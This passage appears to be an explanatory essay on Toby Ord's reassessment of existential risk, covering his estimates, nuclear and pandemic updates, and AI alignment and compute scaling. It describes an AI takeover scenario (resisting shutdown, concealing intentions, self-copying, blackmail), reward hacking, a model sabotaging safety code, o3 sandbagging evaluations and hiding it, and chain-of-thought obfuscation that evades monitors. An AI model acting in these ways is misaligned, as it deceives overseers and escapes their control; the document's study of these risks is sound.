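# Toby Ord's "The Precipice Revisited": Reassessing Existential Risk After Language Models

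## The 2020 estimates and what Ord set out to update

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford University. His early work dealt with global health and poverty, and he helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to find how to help others as much as possible. In March 2020 he published *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, which surveys the ways humanity might lose its future and estimates the probability of each. He reassessed the largest of those risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024 at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area and published as an essay that July. By August 2026, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him, Ord was a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

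In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the obvious example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or a dystopia that humanity could never leave would also count. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but Ord does not treat it as close to an existential catastrophe, because civilisation there carried on.

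The book's estimates cover the hundred years after its publication. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed Ord about them in the podcast episode *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
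| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI makes up more than half of the total, which also includes a few per cent for other human-made dangers, among them technologies nobody has thought of yet.

Ord put the risk at about 1 in 3 if humanity carries on mostly ignoring these dangers, then halved it to 1 in 6 because he expected people to react once AI and biotechnology had produced some alarming near misses. So a government that begins to regulate AI lowers the estimate only if it acts sooner or better than he had assumed.

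### The AI estimate and the scenario behind it

The 1 in 10 for AI is the product of two guesses. Ord gave a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that, if they do, humanity will come through still in charge of its future:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

He based the first guess on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys of AI researchers and the public, which came out near the same figure. The second has less support. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the people trying to make such systems safe find the problem extremely difficult and are not that hopeful, so it is hard to justify much more confidence than 80%. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, cites a 2016 survey in which half of the leading AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5% chance that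 the long-term impact of such AI would be "extremely bad". This suggests a median answer of around 5%, a quarter of Ord's 20%.

The scenario in the extract starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The standard example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017. It had the rules of chess but no human games, so it learned by playing against itself, with the result of each game as the reward. In less time than a professional takes to play two games, it surpassed the best humans and the best traditional programs. The same algorithm far surpassed every human at Go within eight hours. AlphaZero is an agent, though in a very small world, because it takes actions over many steps to reach a goal and adapts to whatever the opponent does to stop it.

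Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value, which is harder to score than a win at chess. Ord thought it was hopeless for designers to write human values into the reward function by hand, because the values are so complex and subtle, and he thought systems that could infer them from people's behavior were a long way off. Even a perfect method of inference would have to deal with people disagreeing with one another and changing their minds. Any agent that developers built in the near term would therefore have only a flawed copy of human values.

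The flaws might hardly matter in a weak agent, but Ord was worried about a very capable one, because certain intermediate steps help with almost any goal. Shutdown would cut off future reward, so an agent that maximises reward has reason to avoid it, even without fear or resentment. It has similar reasons to acquire resources and to prevent anyone from altering the reward function. Because people would predictably interfere, it also has reason to conceal its intentions until they can no longer put up meaningful resistance.

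The system doesn't need robots either. Ord describes an agent that hides copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money through them, and then pays or blackmails people to do its physical work. Human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet. The final step, from having something like the power of a rich criminal underworld to controlling the world, is much more speculative, and Ord lists several possible routes without settling on one. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone; a future in which people survive only to serve the system's purposes would also be a catastrophe.

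The 2020 scenario depends on the AI being an agent. In the same interview Ord said he would be "a lot less worried" about an AI that was very unlike an agent and that nobody was able or willing to turn into one. By 2024 the most advanced systems were language models, which start out much closer to that description. In pre-training, such a model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of human writing, which requires no goal in the outside world. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to turn the model into an agent, so the 2020 scenario was still possible, but it no longer described the leading systems as they stood. The shift to language models was the first of three AI developments that Ord discussed in 2024, followed by racing between companies and new interest from governments.

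### What people changed and what they learned

A risk estimate can change because people have changed the risk itself, or because they have learned that it was always higher or lower than they thought. Ord calls the first kind of change causal and the second evidential. Nobody can take credit for an evidential improvement, but it lasts until better evidence turns up, whereas later decisions can undo a causal one.

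Climate change has had some of each. The damage depends on how much carbon humanity emits, how much warming that carbon produces, and how much harm the warming does. One causal change is in emissions. Many of the most dire predictions assumed RCP 8.5, the worst of four standard pathways for the century, but Ord reports that the world is now heading for somewhere between the two lowest, in part because people acted to reduce emissions.

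The new evidence is about climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. With everything else fixed, a doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming. Feedbacks from water vapour and clouds increase that figure and make it hard to estimate. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which had barely changed in forty years. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that the true value was higher. The latest assessment narrows the range to 2.5 to 4°C and gives a 95% chance that the value is below 5°C. The lower end rose, which is bad news because mild warming now looks less likely. But most of the existential risk was in the extreme cases, and those look less likely too.

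Ord concluded that climate risk was down, but he had no update on how much harm a given amount of warming does. A commenter on *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that between its 2014 and 2022 reports, the IPCC had lowered the temperatures at which it expected many harms, by about a degree in some cases. The commenter still expected the fall in projected warming to matter more. A reply accepted this as a serious negative update and conceded that "mixed" might describe climate risk better. The risk of extreme outcomes is probably still down, though by a smaller margin than the talk implied.

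The direction of change was clearer for nuclear war, where events had altered the risk itself. In the book, Ord had called it "almost unthinkable" that great powers would fight each other within the decade. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and both Moscow and Washington raised the level of their nuclear threats and readiness. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, left the field. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was due to expire in February 2026 with no possibility of renewal, and Ord thought growing arsenals the most likely result. Larger arsenals matter for his estimate of 1 in 1,000, which he had kept low partly because nobody knew of a scientific pathway from a war with *current* arsenals to human extinction. He has since told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that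 nuclear war, a distant memory in 2019, has become a more realistic possibility.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Ord had forecast. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally, and that Russia said it would observe them for as long as the Americans did. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *The Aftermath* that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin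 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Whether arsenals grow, as Ord expected, depends on what the American and Russian governments do without a treaty.

It was harder to judge how the risk from pandemics had changed. Covid was not an existential risk, but it tested defences that would matter in one, and Ord thought those defences performed badly. Countries and political factions cooperated for a few months and then polarised. Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more deadly or more transmissible, continued much as before, even though credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid had escaped from a laboratory. Language models could also teach more people how to make a dangerous pathogen.

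However, researchers produced several different kinds of vaccine within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord was also excited by metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect an unknown virus, and by filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light for indoor air. These technologies work against both natural and engineered pathogens, require little of the public, and are of almost no use to an attacker. He called the overall picture mixed.

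### Numbers that hardly moved

Ord knew his audience wanted new probabilities, but he declined to give any. He said the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far".

The coarse rounding makes this a weaker statement than it sounds, since 1 in 10 stands for anything from about 1 in 30 to about 1 in 3, and the risk of nuclear war could double without changing its entry in the table. The statement is also in slight tension with Ord's 2020 remark to Wiblin and colleagues that the big numbers for uncertain risks could shift the most on the smallest amount of new evidence. A great deal of evidence about AI arrived in the next four years, so the AI figure could stay the same only if the good news and the bad roughly cancelled out.

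The rounding in the AI estimate can hide very different views of how alignment is going. The estimate has two factors, and the first, the chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, has almost certainly risen since 2020. Anyone who now treats it as near certain and keeps Ord's 20% for the second, the chance of losing control, gets a risk of nearly 1 in 5. To stay at 1 in 10, which rounds to the same number, they would have to halve the chance of losing control.

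A more basic complaint is that Ord never gave enough support for his numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this complaint in a long series of posts on climate, AI and biology. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, goes through the book's case on pandemics passage by passage, looking for support for the 1 in 30 estimate. He finds familiar facts about laboratory escapes but no argument for how an escape would lead to the end of civilisation. He says Ord dwells on the Soviet bioweapons programme's 9,000 scientists and tons of smallpox but omits how far the programme was from a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord also worries that biotechnology will eventually reach a group bent on destroying everyone, but Thorstad complains that he ends his discussion of this in rhetorical questions. Most experts are sceptical of such scenarios, so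 Thorstad thinks the burden of proof is on Ord.

Some of this is persuasive. One commenter fairly replied that the estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than anything we have evidence of today. That is a reason to be uncertain, but not a reason to choose 1 in 30 over other estimates.

Ord had answered part of the complaint in advance. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the figures were order-of-magnitude best guesses, that the pages on each risk were not meant to compel readers to accept them, and that it would have been almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" for a whole book without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten. He added that 2% for AI was "not all that different" from his 10% and would call for much the same actions. This answers the charge of false precision well, but it is a weaker reply to Thorstad, who doubts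 the order of magnitude itself. The underlying disagreement is about where to start. Thorstad wants extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim, while Ord thinks one should start from a realistic guess, not from a sceptical position that others must argue him out of.

An exchange in the comments on *The Precipice Revisited* shows how much that choice matters. A commenter named Vasco put the yearly risk of extinction through nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, around a million times lower than Ord's figure. The calculation assumed only a one-in-a-million chance that humanity would die out if food production fell short. Other commenters objected that nobody can be so sure of a model, and that if a model putting the risk at 1 in 1,000 gets a 1% weight, the average cannot fall below 1 in 100,000. Vasco answered that a model with implausible predictions may not deserve even that much weight.

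Thorstad has also argued that high risk estimates, even if correct, tend to weaken the case for work on existential risk. The argument, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the simplest version of such a model, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 1 in 6, the future is worth 5*v*, and removing this century's risk altogether raises that to 6*v*. At 1 in 1,000, the future is worth 999*v*, and removing this century's risk again adds exactly *v*. Doing so is no more valuable when the risk is higher, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. Ord avoids this conclusion by denying that the risk stays constant. He thinks a period this dangerous can last only a handful of centuries,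 because humanity will either fail during it or bring the risk down for good.

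## Why training on human text looked good for alignment

Much of Ord's pessimism about alignment in 2020 came from the difficulty of getting human values into a machine. The leading systems played games, and a system can't learn what people care about from a game of Go. Even in a violent game, Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025, it isn't clear that moving a bullet's pixels into an enemy's has anything to do with killing as people understand it, and it may be just another move, like taking a knight in chess.

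Some people also expected to have very little time to solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI catastrophe, imagined a program that rewrites its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Its designers would have to put in the right values before they started it, when it might not yet understand English. Ord recalled this scenario in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He compared it to building a machine to water an unfamiliar tree, switching it on and hoping it works, when it is much easier to look at the leaves every day.

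Language models improved in public over years, so people could examine them along the way. They also started with an enormous amount of information about human values. In the 2024 talk, Ord estimated that their training text contained about a trillion words, including all of Wikipedia, novels, textbooks and large parts of the internet. Much of that text consists of people judging what other people do. Ord's example is Lizzy Bennet judging Mr Darcy, and he credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell as one of the few who predicted that AI systems would learn about values from books.

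Language models learned about ethics from ordinary pre-training. A model predicts the next lines of *Pride and Prejudice* better if it has learned that a man who insults a woman's family while proposing to her will probably be refused. Similar knowledge helps it predict millions of other books and web pages. As a result, current models can usually tell a user whether an action would make someone feel slighted or upset, and they often give good answers to harder questions in moral philosophy. Ord therefore thought the challenge had shifted from "getting them enough information about ethics" to making them care about it.

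The imitation argument can go further than Ord took it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that seized control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, so a very good imitator should be very unlikely to do it. This is a fair argument for a system that only imitates. However, human writing is also full of fraud, cruelty and conquest, and a model that predicts text well has to predict villains as well as the people who condemn them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Ord thought it was simulating a persona who acts like that. Companies also train models further after they learn to imitate, and the argument doesn't cover how the models behave after that.

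### Systems that are not agents by default

Ord's second reason for hope was that language models start out without goals. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Within Reason, Ord said that a model fresh from pre-training isn't trying to convert the user to a political ideology or get money out of them. The 2020 scenario therefore "doesn't directly apply" to such a model.

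Ord already expected people to make powerful agents out of language models, but he argued that they didn't have to and saw two alternatives. Labs might first build an aligned non-agent system with general, human-level abilities and use it to help develop safety measures for agents. Or governments might outlaw advanced agents, nationally or by international agreement, while everyone kept the benefits of advanced systems that only answer questions.

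Both ideas would be hard to carry out. A basic agent is easy to build from a language model. A short program calls the model repeatedly, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, and returns the results to the model as new text. A law against agents would therefore have to govern what people do with a model, which is harder to inspect than the model itself. Building non-agents first would require a lab to hold back a very profitable product while its rivals may be getting ready to sell one. A non-agent can also do great harm in the wrong hands. Ord's example is a system that truthfully answers scientific questions, and so lets a would-be terrorist with undergraduate biology do work that normally requires a professor.

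In 2024, Ord called the effects of the shift to language models "quite mixed", because training on human text had also produced very rapid gains in capability and made the labs depend on large companies for compute. He was more positive in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he described the imitation of human values and the lack of agency by default as "real gifts". But when Wiblin asked whether his 1 in 10 estimate of existential risk from AI had gone up or down, he said he wasn't sure.

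Ord stressed that nobody had chosen language models for their safety. They turned out to be the easiest way to make capable AI, and he thought "somewhat random aspects" of the technology had done more for safety than deliberate effort. This should make people less confident that the safety advantages will last. If companies took the safer route because it was the easiest, they will presumably leave it once another route works better.

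### Knowing and caring

Wiblin summed up the remaining worry by saying that a model "may know, but doesn't care", and Ord agreed. "Care" here refers to what controls the model's behaviour, not to its feelings. The model has information about right and wrong, but that information may not determine what it does when its training also rewards something else.

An ethics exam can't settle this, because a system can pass a test for the wrong reason. Ord gives the example of image-recognition systems that outperform people but rely partly on the background. People tend to photograph dogs from above, so the angle at which the lines of the room converge can be an easier clue than the dog itself. A language model might likewise give decent answers because they score well, and behave differently when decent answers don't.

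In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a long argument about what the knowledge is worth with a post on the forum LessWrong, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He thought people at MIRI should have become more optimistic after GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One of his examples was a talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the sorcerer's apprentice from *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom's objective is only to fill the cauldron, it floods the workshop. The apprentice also cares about the floor, about nobody drowning and about countless other things, and writing all of them into an objective seemed very hard.

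Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to supplying the missing objective. It can judge an outcome described to it about as well as an ordinary person can. He distinguished this from merely understanding human values, because a machine that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. Anyone can ask GPT-4 for its judgements, and a developer could in principle use them to score another system. He did not say that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 had solved alignment.

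Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. He said MIRI had always assumed that a superintelligence could predict what people value, and that the difficulty was getting those values into its preferences. He compared better predictions of human values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help a little, though friction was never the main obstacle.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on the question of danger. Barnett's scoring function is useful only if something makes a powerful system act on it, and a system that optimises hard for GPT-4's approval is pushed towards outcomes that GPT-4 approves of by mistake. Still, Barnett is right that one part of the problem got much easier. The two disagree mostly about what MIRI meant years earlier, which matters more for MIRI's reputation as a forecaster than for estimates of the risk today.

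Whatever MIRI meant, Barnett's point applies to Ord. Someone who accepted *The Precipice*'s 20% estimate for losing control because human values seemed hard to specify should now lower it somewhat. His point doesn't weaken the book's other argument, about the intermediate steps that help with almost any goal.

### Experiments on how conduct generalises

Knowledge of human values doesn't seem to firmly control a model's behaviour, since a small amount of unrelated training can override it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave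 humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. This time the broad misalignment did not appear. The code was just as bad in both cases, so it can't explain the effect alone. What the example implies about the assistant also seems to matter, and an assistant that secretly sabotages its user is a recognisable kind of character.

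Nobody at a company would deliberately train a product that way, but reward hacking can produce something similar by accident. A model hacks its reward when it scores well on the training signal in a way its designers did not want. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic, chosen because cheating worked in them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it got worse on every measure of misalignment they used, although they had not trained it to misbehave in those ways. It tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time when given a task connected with safety research.

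Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent, so talking to a model may not reveal its misalignment. The researchers found a much simpler remedy that worked better, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

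These results complicate the imitation argument in a way Ord's talk didn't anticipate. Human text associates cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and a model that has learned this association may carry it over into its own behaviour. So a model's knowledge of human values may help a narrow fault spread. The same knowledge also gives developers a simple way to limit the spread, because the meaning of an action depends on what they say about it.

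The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Tice, Radmard, Ratnam and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied how much of the pre-training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Frontier models get far more of that later training, so the benefit might be smaller for them, but the study supports the idea that the text a model is trained on can affect its behaviour as well as its knowledge. Developers could therefore try to bring about some of what Ord had put down to luck.

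### The return of agents

By 2025 Ord was calling his talk the "high water mark" of these changes. Developers had returned to reinforcement learning, this time starting from language models, to get past the limits of imitation in areas such as mathematics and programming. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he described how this brought agency back in stages.

GPT-3, an early language model, did not have goals in the sense that a game-playing agent does. ChatGPT was later trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Ord thought this added some agency, but that the model was still "only really thinking one move ahead", to the reward for its next reply. Training on long programming and mathematics problems goes well beyond that, since the model has to take many steps before it gets feedback on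 whether they worked.

The agents brought back an old problem, in which systems earn rewards without doing the task as intended. Ord recalls an Atari game in which a system found that crossing the edge of the screen brought up a new map. It went back and forth until a prize appeared nearby, grabbed it and returned to the edge, which scored more points per minute than playing properly. Newer models do something similar when they write software. If a model can see the three test cases its program must pass, it may write a program that handles only those three. It may even have the program print the answers directly, so that it seems to run very fast. Ord compares such models to a clever student who cares only about what the examiner wants to hear.

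Some of the behaviour is worse than cheating on a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to examine the private reasoning of a model called o3. In some cases the testers let o3 learn that it would not be deployed if it did too well at a certain task. It deliberately did badly, and reasoned that it needed to hide this from its examiners. Researchers say a system is scheming when it knowingly deceives its user to pursue a goal that differs from the user's. Ord said the models had become "more like agents again", which he found "quite sad".

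This weakens his second reason for hope more than his first. Models still have the information about human values after reinforcement learning, and the pre-training experiment suggests that some of its influence on behaviour survives too. But the leading companies did not wait to learn from aligned non-agents how to make agents safe, and the 2020 scenario again describes the kind of system they are building.

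### Reasoning in plain English

The testers could catch o3 because it wrote its reasoning in something close to plain English. Modern models produce a chain of thought before they answer, and people can mostly read it because the models learned from human text. Ord said this would have seemed shocking when his book came out. The most capable models happened to work this way through no achievement of the safety community, and he called the result "manna from heaven".

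*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao et al., 2025) measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps to catch cheating. A weaker model monitored a stronger OpenAI model on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then penalised the stronger model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it. Ord thinks OpenAI deserves credit for deciding not to train on the chain of thought, because there will always be commercial pressure to make embarrassing reasoning look better.

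A company could also lose this advantage by adopting a design that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, or one that does much more work in a single forward pass (the run of the network that produces the next piece of text). Researchers could still try to interpret the network's internal activity, but Ord considers that much harder.

Ord wants the field to treat such research as a moral matter. He said in July 2026 that if someone published a method that made reasoning illegible and substantially increased capability, it might be the worst research anyone had ever done, worse than the invention of chemical weapons. He guessed that such a method would probably do something like halve the compute needed, which companies achieve by other means every couple of months. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the interview, lists agreements between companies, research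 standards and whistleblower protection as ways to strengthen the norm he sees forming. Ord also suggested that companies promise not to be the first to use such a method, which would let them respond if a rival broke the rule. He admitted that it might be quite hard to check whether a rival had broken it.

He models his proposal on the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which grew stronger with each war that ended without their use. He also points to human cloning and genetic enhancement. Intellectuals around 1900 widely assumed that societies would breed better humans once they knew how, but today almost nobody wants to. The cloning comparison is weaker than he suggests, since an AI company stands to gain much more from a cheaper model than a laboratory does from a cloned human. But his proposal only requires a handful of companies to give up a fairly small advantage that, as far as Wiblin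 knew, none of them had yet gone very far in pursuing.

A norm protects visible reasoning less well when nobody chooses to give it up. As ordinary training makes models more capable, they can do more in each forward pass and have less need to write their steps down. By late 2026 there was growing evidence that frontier models were solving hard problems without visible reasoning, which made the chain of thought a less complete guide to how they reached their answers.

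## Compute, scaling and the forecast of a plateau near human level

In his 2024 talk, Ord also forecast how fast language models would improve. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass through the range of human ability very quickly, because the range is narrow and nothing about it would slow an accelerating system. Ord thought language models might instead level off there, because learning from human writing pulls them up quickly, but only towards the level of that writing. They could still know more subjects than any person and write faster, but "without some new approach" they might not beat the best humans in each area. If developers found new kinds of training, progress might go back to its earlier, slower speed.

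Training on human text never strictly limited models to human level. Scientific papers report results that surprised their authors, and a model that could predict those results from a paper's introduction would know more than the people who wrote it. But models can learn much less about such things from human text than about what people already know, so it was reasonable to guess that progress would slow near human level.

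### The scaling paradox

In 2025 Ord turned to what the labs were getting for their compute. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay from January of that year, Ord went back to the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which had persuaded several pioneers of the field to build much larger models. They relate compute to test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On OpenAI's graph, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. A million is about 2 multiplied by itself twenty times, so compute has to double twenty times for the loss to halve:

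loss ∝ compute^(−1/20) = compute^(−0.05)

GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again. By this formula, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only about a fifth. Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. But he argues that they lower the whole curve of required compute without making it any less steep.

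GPT-3 nevertheless seemed far more capable than GPT-2. Ord's explanation is that small falls in loss came with large gains in usefulness, and that the labs had room to spend much more. A company could still afford an experiment too expensive for any computer science department.

Measuring returns by loss makes them look worse than another measure might. Loss is a logarithm, so when it falls from 6 to 3, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text falls from the equivalent of about 400 equally likely options to about 20. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord allowed that loss might be a bad measure, but his point about cost doesn't depend on it. Each further improvement of the same size needs many times more compute than the last, and at some point nobody can pay for the next one.

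By late 2024 that point seemed close. Journalists reported that OpenAI was disappointed with a model that used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and similar reports came from other labs. A likely reason was that the labs were running out of good text.

### Paying for thinking time

The labs turned to inference scaling, which improves answers by using more compute each time a model runs. Ord compares pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference scaling to giving the employee more time to write a report.

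Ord's extreme example is a preview of OpenAI's o3, which did very well on visual puzzles that were hard for earlier models. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, with each attempt about as long as a fifty-page paper, and gave the most common answer. This cost over $1,000 per puzzle, while Ord's ten-year-old could solve one in a couple of minutes. The preview used roughly a thousand times as much compute as o1, so the results were consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1.

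A company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord writes the total compute over a model's lifetime roughly as

*C* ≈ *ND* + *C*(post-training) + *dNI*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens (pieces of text) in pre-training, *d* the number of answers the model gives and *I* the number of tokens in each answer. With his rough figures for a GPT-4-level model, the last term overtakes the first after about ten billion answers, and leading commercial models usually get that far. Making each answer ten times longer then multiplies most of the bill by ten. A tenfold increase in pre-training compute, by contrast, usually goes half into more parameters and half into more data, so it makes each answer only about three times dearer.

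Ord reports that a tenfold increase in inference often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. If the more favourable figure holds, and a GPT generation is rounded up to a 100-fold increase in compute, getting two generations' worth of progress from inference alone would make every use 10,000 times as expensive. An hour of work that used to cost $1 would cost $10,000. Even if prices fell tenfold every year, it would take four years to get back to $1.

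Inference scaling has some benefits for safety. The first system to match a human expert might cost more than the expert, which would give researchers time to study it and politicians time to see it before it spread. A lab that had just finished training a model also couldn't run as many copies of it. On the other hand, rich users would get better answers than everyone else, and a company could privately run its model at a level nobody outside had seen. Inference scaling also undermines compute thresholds, which count only the compute used in training.

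In December 2025 Ord used data from METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, to check whether the hourly cost of AI agents was rising. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes 50% of the time. Ord estimated that AI agents cost between 40 cents and $40 per human-hour of work at their most efficient. At the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. He warned that the OpenAI prices were METR's estimates and might be several times too high, and he called the result moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising.

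Time horizons are also a poor guide to reliability. In May 2025 Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, so that one with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. On this model, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. In February 2026 he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, which found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than Ord had thought, but they are probably even less reliable on short ones.

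### What reinforcement learning could add

Labs had to train models to make good use of more thinking time, which they did with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming. In October 2025 Ord tried to separate the training's own benefit from that of the longer reasoning by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumed it was built on.

| Benchmark | Gain with reasoning of the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
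|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

Longer reasoning accounted for between 63% and 92% of the improvement. The split is a little artificial, because the model could use the longer reasoning only after the training. But it matters for cost, because users pay for the reasoning with every question, and on the first benchmark it was up to 30 times as long.

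Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord examined how far labs could scale up reinforcement learning. On a school mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference typically raised a model's score from 20% to 80%. The same rise took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Using this and outside estimates of how inference compares with pre-training, he guessed that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

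Reinforcement learning is less efficient than pre-training because a model may work through thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, whereas in pre-training it gets feedback on every token it predicts. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute.

Labs could still scale up reinforcement learning at first without adding much to total training compute, because they started with so little of it. If it accounts for 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by less than a tenth. Once it matches pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A millionfold increase from there would mean replacing every chip in xAI's huge data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord concluded that the gains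 available for little extra compute were nearly over, and that the industry may no longer have a way to turn more compute into more intelligence.

The method also works best where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a million proofs and learn from the ones that pass. Ord has pointed out that an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

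But reinforcement learning is not limited to human-level performance, and Ord had already described a way to avoid some of the computing costs. In 2017 DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero with a method now called iterated distillation and amplification. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win from a given board position. A search program then called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which gave much stronger play but took more compute. DeepMind trained the network to predict what the search would choose, so that it played better without searching, and then repeated the process with the improved network.

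Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, while the best humans were rated in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about as good as a human professional.

A lab could try the same with a language model. It would let the model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers directly, and repeat. The long reasoning would be done during training and would not have to be repeated for each user. Ord said in February 2025 that it was not at all clear this would work, and that it might work only in areas such as mathematics and coding. If it did work, models could improve very quickly inside a company before anyone outside knew.

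### Ord's timelines

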